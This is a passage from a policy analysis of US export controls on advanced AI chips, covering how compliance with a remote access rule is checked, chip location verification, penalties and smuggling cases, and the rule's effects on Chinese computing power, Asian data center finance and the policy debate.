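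The Johor operator does not have to end any of its three contracts. If all 300 of the reseller's chips serve restricted companies and the retailer runs only its recommender system, the operator has to move 143 chips to other customers or get a license. It could offer the developer or the reseller a lower price, a shorter contract or different chips at a site not linked to this one. It should start talking to them while the license application is pending, because BIS may not decide before February 17.

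## How compliance is checked and violations punished

An inspector in a Johor data center can count the servers, read their serial numbers and confirm that they are running. These checks are good evidence that the chips are where the license requires, but they reveal little about who uses them, because a rack of H100s looks the same whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or an AI developer in Beijing. The remote access rule depends on who the customers are and how much computing power they get, so BIS needs records as well as inspections.

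| What BIS needs to know | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips in the right building? | A count that matches serial numbers to the maker's sales records | It covers only the day of the visit. |
| How many chips can restricted companies use? | The operator's records of which customer has which chips | The operator keeps the records. |
| Who is the customer? | Ownership documents, payments and login records | Resellers can stand between the operator and the real user. |
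| Is the customer training a model or running one? | Job logs, power use and network traffic | The patterns overlap. |
| What is the model for? | Contracts, interviews and tips | A general-purpose model has many uses. |

### Inspections before and after shipment

BIS uses the term *end-use check* for both pre-license checks and *post-shipment verifications*. In a post-shipment verification, officials visit after delivery to see whether the goods arrived and the recipient is using them as agreed. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates make many of these visits, and BIS sends agents from the United States to make others.

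In 2024 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers worldwide, and a single officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia. BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, but that total covers every kind of controlled product, not just chips. Congress has since raised the bureau's budget to about $235 million for 2026.

An officer who visited one of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects each week would need more than two years to visit them all. By then the first sites would have new tenants and probably new chips. BIS can inspect the riskiest sites instead, but it needs good information to identify them.

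BIS also needs the host government's permission to enter a foreign building, even if a license condition obliges the operator to admit inspectors. In China, the Commerce Ministry has to arrange the visits. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which takes away license exceptions and adds paperwork to other sales. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

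### Reports, customer records and tips

When Nvidia's chips go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, no American customs office records the shipment. BIS therefore depends heavily on sales records, such as those it requested from Nvidia in the Megaspeed case. If Nvidia sold the chips to a server maker first, investigators have to trace them through that company as well.

Reports are most useful when BIS can compare several of them. Suppose suppliers report shipping 5,000 H100s to an operator in Johor, but the operator's tenant list accounts for only 4,000. The missing 1,000 might be spares or might have been moved elsewhere, and an inspector can ask which. Comparing reports will not expose a customer's false statement if the operator and its suppliers all repeat it.

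Operators' customer records matter most for checking remote use, but BIS usually sees them only if a license requires reports or if it asks for them. BIS can get them more easily from a company that wants more chips than from one that has all it needs.

Tips can reveal what counts and logs don't. An employee of a Singapore contractor may know that the contractor's real client is in Beijing, even if every document in the data center names the contractor. Competitors and former employees also have reasons to come forward, and American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. In 2025 senators proposed giving a share of the resulting fines to people who report chip smuggling.

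### Checking a chip's location remotely

The leading proposal for checking a chip's location is to have a trusted computer, called a landmark, send the chip a message and time its reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a message and its reply have to travel 5,200 kilometers. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond:

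5,200 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds

Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so in practice a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds, while a reply from a chip in Johor could take only a few milliseconds. If the landmark accepts only replies that arrive within 5 milliseconds, any chip that passes must be within 750 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. This limit assumes a round trip at the speed of light, 300 kilometers per millisecond (5 × 300 ÷ 2).

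A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network can delay even a nearby chip's reply. A chip that is switched off does not reply, so this method could not have located the H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. The method is also too coarse to enforce some license conditions. If an operator moved 800 chips from Johor to Kuala Lumpur, the reply time would increase by about 3 milliseconds, which a landmark in Singapore might detect, but it would not detect a move across the street.

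Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared this approach with several others in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They assessed whether each method's results could be verified, how accurate and secure it was, and whether it could be repeated. They preferred message timing, backed by physical inspections to investigate leads, over video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software. Timing also becomes cheaper relative to physical inspections as the number of chips grows.

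They expect location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but they also think the methods' significant shortcomings have received too little attention. They recommend letting companies choose and test their own methods before BIS makes any of them compulsory. Those trials would therefore have to establish how often a system would raise false alarms in working data centers.

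Even a low rate of false alarms could be a problem. If a system checked 100,000 chips a day and one compliant chip in a thousand failed, it would produce 100 false alarms daily, too many for BIS to send an inspector to each. Repeating the test would clear most of the chips that failed because of a busy network, but not those that were offline for repairs.

CSET also recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks, so that neither chipmakers nor their customers would be checking their own compliance. In late 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets operators monitor their chips, including the chips' location, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

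Location checks would help most against smuggling. They would do little to enforce the remote access rule, because a chip in Johor would pass even while a Beijing company was using it.

### Measuring use, and telling training from running

Cloud operators already meter their customers' use for billing. In principle, a chip or server could also produce a signed record that the operator could not alter afterward. The record would have to show how many chips each customer could use at once, because the remote access rule's threshold limits capacity, not chip-hours. It would not show who owned the customer, so someone would still have to check that separately.

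Some license conditions and BIS's policy on catch-all controls make it important to know whether a customer is training a model. Besides how long jobs last and when the chips are busy, two other traces can help tell training from running:

- *Power.* In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in step. The load from a chatbot depends more on how many people are using it.
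- *Network traffic.* Servers that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 26 billion weights, one full set of updates at 16 bits per weight is about 52 gigabytes, and a run can involve many thousands of exchanges. A chatbot sending 50 words a second to each of 1,000 users would produce well under a megabyte a second.

The contrast in network traffic is large, but most training traffic stays inside the data center. The operator could see it, while an inspector monitoring only the building's internet connection might not. Power readings for a whole building are also hard to interpret when it has dozens of tenants.

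Training a model and running a finished one are becoming harder to tell apart by how the chips are used. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and then adjusts its weights according to the results, so the chips can spend much of their time generating answers, just as they would for paying users. A company that uses a finished model to process millions of documents may keep its chips busy day and night, as a training run would.

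Even an accurate detection method could flag mostly innocent customers if few were breaking the rules. Suppose 1,000 tenants say they only run models, and 10 of them are secretly training. A method that catches nine of the 10 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag about 59 tenants, of whom only nine, or 15 percent, would be training. Accuracy measured on ordinary jobs would probably also be too optimistic, because a customer with something to hide may change how it runs its jobs. These methods would be better for choosing whom to question than for proving a violation.

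Even a perfect test for training would do little to enforce the remote access rule, because running a model counts toward its threshold too.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips that go abroad. As of December 9, 2026, the act was in the House's final text of the annual defense bill but had not become law, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had signaled his support on December 3. The defense bill nearly always passes, so the measure has a much better chance as part of it than alone.

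The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill allows several kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits, company statements about where their chips are, and location signals. The requirement would apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips. Under that wording, a chip already in Johor might not need a mechanism until its owner sold it or changed its use.

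The choice of mechanism would largely determine how useful the law was. A statement from the operator is easy to obtain but depends on the operator's honesty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. A company that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. The department could fix this by requiring in its own rules that audits happen at short notice.

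In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both claims can be true, because a company may be able to build a feature that nobody has yet tested at scale.

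### Penalties for foreign companies

The US government can impose several penalties on a foreign company, some without proving a violation. The maximum civil penalty below took effect in January 2025.

| Measure | Maximum or main effect | When the government can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher | After a violation, often without proof of knowledge |
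| Criminal conviction | $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals | After a willful violation |
| Denial order | A ban on taking part in transactions subject to the EAR | After a violation or certain criminal convictions |
| Temporary denial order | The same ban for 180 days, which BIS can renew | To prevent an imminent violation |
| Entity List | A license requirement, often with a presumption of denial | When BIS sees a significant risk to US interests |

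For AI chips, twice the value of the transaction usually exceeds the fixed amount and so sets the maximum civil fine. At the price in Speedmatrix's H100 order, about $30,600 per chip, an operator that sold 50 chips without a license would face a maximum fine of roughly $3.1 million. The calculation is less clear for an illegal rental. If an operator starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company without a license, BIS treats this as an in-country transfer and could base the fine on the value of the chips, which would make the maximum about $61 million. The operator would argue that BIS should count only the rent.

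Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets is difficult. BIS can make payment a condition of future export privileges, which works only if the company wants more American goods. Prosecutors also need to bring a defendant to court. The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia and Singapore but not with China, and a court may refuse extradition if the conduct is not a crime in its own country. Renting chips to a Chinese company is not a crime in Malaysia, though lying to a supplier could be.

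Losing access to chips is the more serious threat for most foreign operators. Under a denial order, a company may not buy or otherwise benefit from items subject to the EAR, and others may not help it do so. An Entity List entry has a similar effect when BIS presumes that it will deny licenses. Bot Mutiny notes that the committee that makes these listings includes officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, which will make it hard for Alibaba to get Apex off the list.

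In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. It also said export control fines were 18 times higher than under President Biden, but gave no totals. In 2023 the Biden administration fined the disk maker Seagate and its Singapore affiliate $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion, so the departments may have been comparing something narrower than total fines.

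### Threats against host countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put pressure on a data center's host government. In the November 2026 rule, it threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, more license requirements and a lower status. It also warned that people and companies involved could face Entity List designations or temporary export bans.

Malaysian-owned operators already need a license for every advanced AI chip, so further license requirements might instead apply to American companies in Malaysia, which are now exempt. Adding Malaysia to Country Group D:5 could do more damage, because every company headquartered there would become a restricted company, even when buying chips for a site in Japan. That is unlikely because D:5 lists countries under arms embargoes. Import restrictions would probably require a separate law, such as the one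 President Trump used for his chip tariff.

BIS does not define what it means to tolerate evasion. A government might look lenient because it has too few inspectors or because its own law allows the conduct. The threat also affects companies that have done nothing wrong, which gives them a reason to press their government to act. Malaysia and Singapore had intensified their investigations before BIS announced the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, so the threat does not explain those efforts.

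### The Megaspeed case

In June 2025, about a year into the Megaspeed investigation, BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took charge of the criminal investigation. Neither BIS nor the Department of Justice has published the findings from the visit.

BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until about 17 months after the visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). President Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been careful not to upset China. Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least the visit, so the need to keep it secret from the company would not explain the delay.

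Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would block AI chips, because BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to cover foreign-made products, and most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. BIS replied that the listing does cover them because existing rules bring such chips under US law. BIS has the better argument on advanced AI chips, since the foreign direct product rule for them now applies worldwide. The missing footnote could still matter for other foreign-made equipment that a data center needs.

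On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the chief executive of a Chinese electronics company. Two other people are defendants in the same indictment. Prosecutors allege that Shao conspired with others to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China, and used front companies to hide that some orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. They also allege that the scheme deceived US inspectors about where the servers were (ChinaTechNews, *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). If so, inspectors need to confirm that each machine works and is the one in the sales records.

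No court has ruled on these allegations. According to The Business Times, prosecutors were still examining Megaspeed's own role the next day. The reported charges concern servers that allegedly went to China, not Alibaba's alleged remote use of chips in Johor. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could help show whether chips are missing, but Megaspeed is paying for it, so BIS would want to check the results. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the Entity List announcement that Singapore would continue its own investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked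 Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### Cases in Singapore and Texas

Singapore has prosecuted people over how they bought servers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would receive the machines. In November 2026 it charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers. Tom's Hardware described these servers as smuggled in its headline, but its article says only that they "may contain" Nvidia chips. The November case had no reported outcome by early December.

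Fraud charges let Singapore act without enforcing American export law. Prosecutors must prove that the buyer deceived the supplier, but not that the chips needed a US license. The written statements that suppliers collect from customers are therefore more valuable, because a false one may be a crime where the customer is based.

In October 2025 a Houston-area company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department said that between October 2024 and May 2025 they had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and had received more than $50 million from China. The defendants and much of the evidence were in the United States, where investigators could obtain bank records and seize goods without asking a foreign government for help.

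## What the restrictions have achieved and what they cost

So far the restrictions have changed where Chinese companies train their models more than they have stopped them from training. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad equal to about a million H100s, according to the most detailed public estimate. The remote access rule of November 2026 is the first broad attempt to cut off that supply. It has already imposed costs on Asian loan markets, but any effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear.

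### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use. To compare different chips, he converted each to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

| Source of computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
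| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for rented chips comes from a simulation. Zakaria gave each known overseas project a range of possible sizes. The most important project is a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He added ranges for other data centers in Asia, Europe and the United States, then a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The simulation drew values from these ranges many times, and he used the median result. The multiplier is mostly guesswork. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, but none would tell him.

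Two checks support Zakaria's total, though not the rented part of it. In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated that China's AI companies would need about 2.8 million as well, based on their known work. One of Zakaria's readers pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, as is usual in Chinese statistics, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with 1.8 million in Zakaria's three categories of chips inside China.

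Estimates of the rented share differ more. Rented chips make up about 36 percent of Zakaria's total. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the share at 23 percent in 2026 and says it could reach 32 percent in 2027, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives only lower and upper bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Losing all of its rented chips would therefore probably reduce China's computing power by between a quarter and a third, but the evidence doesn't rule out a much larger loss.

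### Chinese models trained abroad

In the best-documented case, a small one, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers, according to Asia Times, citing a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report. They apparently broke no law. If each server held eight H100s, the engineers had about 2,400 chips, roughly three times the number that now triggers the remote access rule.

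The Irish Times reported in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. By August 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). The timing doesn't show where Moonshot trained K3, and developers rarely disclose where they train their models.

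The delay in sending data between China and the data centers doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large-scale training, although Zakaria suspects it does. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, and engineers can deliver the training data beforehand, as the four engineers from Beijing did. A reader of Zakaria's article suggested that China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

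Chinese companies' behavior also suggests they need these chips. Days before BIS announced the rule, Reuters reported that some were asking overseas data centers to reserve capacity and that a large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. But in August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China's models as equal to those of the G7 countries and their partners. It rated the G7 group as dominant in chips and cloud services, however.

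Chinese developers closed much of the gap while they could legally rent the chips they couldn't buy. Their progress is therefore weak evidence of what they could do without those chips, and the small remaining gap doesn't show that chip controls don't work. The controls also seem to have changed what Chinese developers work on. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's AI industry concentrates on efficiency, adoption and uses in the physical world, partly because large amounts of computing power and capital are hard to get. Beijing's own priorities also encourage this focus, so it is hard to tell how much of it is due to US policy.

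### What could replace the rented chips

By Zakaria's count, replacing all the computing power that Chinese companies rent would take more AI chips than China has made so far. The shortfall may be larger, because he counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as 77 percent of an H100, while DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs at about 60 percent, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using their figure would lower the Chinese-made total by about 109,000 H100-equivalents.

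With American companies largely gone from China's high-end AI chip market, Chinese suppliers can win most of it and still make few chips by world standards. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects domestic products to take nearly 90 percent of that market this year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Epoch thinks Huawei's figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

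American chips could fill the gap sooner. If nearly all of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China are H200s, they equal about 86 percent of what Zakaria estimates Chinese companies rent. The United States could therefore cut off China's access to a million rented chips while selling it almost as many, although Beijing's import limits have so far kept most of the approved chips out.

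Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, saves a great deal of computing power late in training. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train an existing Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. The result solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics test, while a version that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error solved 47 percent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to 4 billion tokens, compared with the 18 trillion Alibaba had used to build the original model.

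Distillation still requires someone to build the original model, which takes most of the computing. It also works best for catching up, because the student model learns from what its teacher can already do. It helps a developer with fewer chips stay some months behind the leader, but it's a poor way to take the lead.

Replacing a million rented chips by renting below the threshold would take more than 1,350 unconnected data centers, each renting out the 757 H100s the rule allows. This isn't a realistic substitute for large clusters, but it could still serve smaller workloads.

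Looking for a cloud company outside American control doesn't help much, because five US companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and US law covers most of the chips that everyone else owns. The largest legal alternative is computing power in the United States, where the remote access rule doesn't apply. King estimates that the main American cloud companies have the equivalent of about 16 million H100s worldwide. One million H100-equivalents would be about 6 percent of that total, though many of the companies' chips are abroad or already in use.

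The restrictions do not limit who may host a Chinese model once its developer has published it. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's chips and cloud services help those models spread.

### Four loans worth $7.8 billion

On November 25, Bloomberg reported that lenders had slowed or paused four loans, totaling $7.8 billion, for Asian data centers that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report and names three of the borrowers. A Chinese summary by the financial site CFi.CN adds a $300 million loan in Thailand. This is probably the fourth loan, since it brings the total to $7.75 billion.

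| Borrower | Loan | Known Chinese customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders held off to make more checks. |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks are reassessing the loan. |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank decided not to take part. |
| Thai data center | $300 million | Not named | A private credit fund withdrew. |

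The Bridge loan accounts for 85 percent of the total. Bloomberg reported no cancellations, but bankers in Singapore expected loans for AI chips in the region to slow by six to twelve months.

Lenders are also changing their terms. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to the Bridge loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls, and a breach could let the banks declare a default. Other lenders want proof of a US license before they release money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). An operator that accepts this condition can't finish its building on time unless BIS decides on the license in time. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that banks are allowing for the possibility that some borrowers never get a license.

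The rule isn't the only cause, since many Malaysian deals had stalled before BIS announced it. But analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote that lenders would probably stay careful even if Washington reversed the rule, because they had seen how far US policy can reach.

Southeast Asian banks have the most to lose. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated data center loans in the region since 2023, of which Southeast Asian banks provided 31 percent, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. She estimates that at least 32 percent of operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. American investors are also exposed, since US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling all four. CFi.CN reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, has paused its plan to list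 shares in the United States.

### How governments and companies responded

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore's government would facilitate American checks on how companies use the chips, but that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. On December 1 the US official Jacob Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" (AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026)). According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry said that US investigators did little to help with the country's server fraud cases despite repeated requests.

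Malaysia has more at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but had become more selective. A former project manager thought up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. He also said operators reserve more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price, so some of that capacity may never have been likely.

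Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's acceptance of the rule for American companies is weak evidence that he accepts the remote access rule, because he described a different requirement. According to The Straits Times, he said the US required chips produced by American companies in Malaysia to go only to the United States. The remote access rule covers chips imported into Malaysia for data centers. He may have been describing a separate part of the trade negotiations, or he may have misunderstood the rule.

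Of the five countries that BIS added, only Brazil was outside Southeast Asia. President Lula's government was assessing the impact the day after the announcement (Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026)). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, says the rule could affect a planned federal supercomputer and the private data centers that Brazil encourages through its Redata program. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, cites ByteDance's data center in the state of Ceará as an example of the computing services that Brazil hopes to sell abroad. ByteDance uses recommender systems heavily, but the exception for them wouldn't exempt the site from the license it now needs because it is in Brazil.

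China has threatened countermeasures, the strongest of which may involve rare earths. Garcia Herrero expects the outcome to depend on trade talks before the current truce ends on January 10.

Chip and cloud companies worry most about future restrictions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments oppose the Remote Access Security Act because it would give the US government sweeping power over a cross-border service. Nvidia's immediate plans are unclear. Singapore's deputy prime minister said on November 27 that his government had not confirmed whether the company had stopped shipping servers to the country.

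### Trust in American models after June 2026

Data center operators had a published rule to follow, but Anthropic's foreign customers had a few hours' warning at most when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026. Fable 5 stayed unavailable for more than two weeks. The customers had done nothing wrong and had no way to restore their access. A Canadian or German company that builds its product on an American model now has to consider that this could happen again.

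Europeans were already arguing about this kind of risk. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package. The Anthropic letter is a stronger example for those who want Europe to buy from its own suppliers, because it affected ordinary businesses that were not under sanctions.

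However, Europe can't easily replace the American technology it buys. The European Commission has planned up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but most of those chips would probably be American designs and subject to the EAR. A European company could protect itself from another letter by downloading an open-weight model. Many of the best are Chinese, so distrust of American suppliers could help the developers that the controls are meant to hold back.

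It's much harder to show that customers left, because Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too and the restrictions ended quickly. More likely, foreign companies will sign up a second supplier and make their software easier to move between suppliers, which would not show up as lost sales for some time.

### Three positions

Supporters of tighter limits see computing power as America's main advantage and want to protect it while it lasts. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says it is likely to be "the decisive factor" and that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The Institute for Progress (IFP) opposes large sales of H200-class chips because China can't make chips as good in similar quantities. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that if AI systems that build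 their successors are dangerous enough to justify slowing down, the United States can risk doing so only if China slows down too.

Jensen Huang and others who favor conditional sales think that cutting China off speeds up its own chip industry and gives up a chance to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes a similar case, though it accepts that the controls gained time. One version of this policy would let Chinese companies keep renting computing power, but only from large American cloud companies, which US officials can supervise more easily than a small operator in Johor.

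A third group cares most about how the government makes the rules. Anthropic, which also wants tighter chip limits, asked in June for a transparent process set out in law. *Weekly: On remote access compute*, a newsletter post, calls for a law that makes cloud providers verify their customers and report them to the government. Zakaria wants something similar, partly because nobody can judge the current policy without better data. Carnegie notes that the Remote Access Security Act would still leave BIS to decide hard questions about what counts as an export when the product is a cloud service.

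### The facts they disagree about

The dispute between tighter limits and conditional sales depends heavily on how fast China can make its own chips. Rhodium estimated how many times larger the US stock of computing power would be than everything available to Chinese companies in 2030:

| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
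| Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

In both columns, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But Huang argues that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow faster. If he is right, the top left cell should be compared with the bottom right, and the US lead is 5 times in both. On Rhodium's figures, his policy could therefore match strict enforcement by 2030 and earn more money in the meantime, but only if US policy has a large effect on Chinese chipmaking. That is doubtful, because Beijing is already turning away H200s it could have.

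The size of the American lead before 2030 also matters. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. A larger lead would matter a great deal if AI soon becomes able to improve itself and the first country to reach that point keeps its lead, as many supporters of tighter limits expect. Huang sees self-improvement as another step in normal development. If he is right, a temporary lead matters much less.

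Analysts disagree about whether dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage, and the evidence is mixed. Malaysian operators hurried to cut ties with blacklisted companies because they need more of the chips, but Beijing has responded to its dependence by trying to end it.

How much Chinese companies rent should be the easiest of these facts to establish. Existing services must apply for licenses before the February deadline, and their applications should give BIS its first systematic count of the largest rentals. Outsiders may have to keep estimating unless Congress or the Commerce Department publishes the totals.
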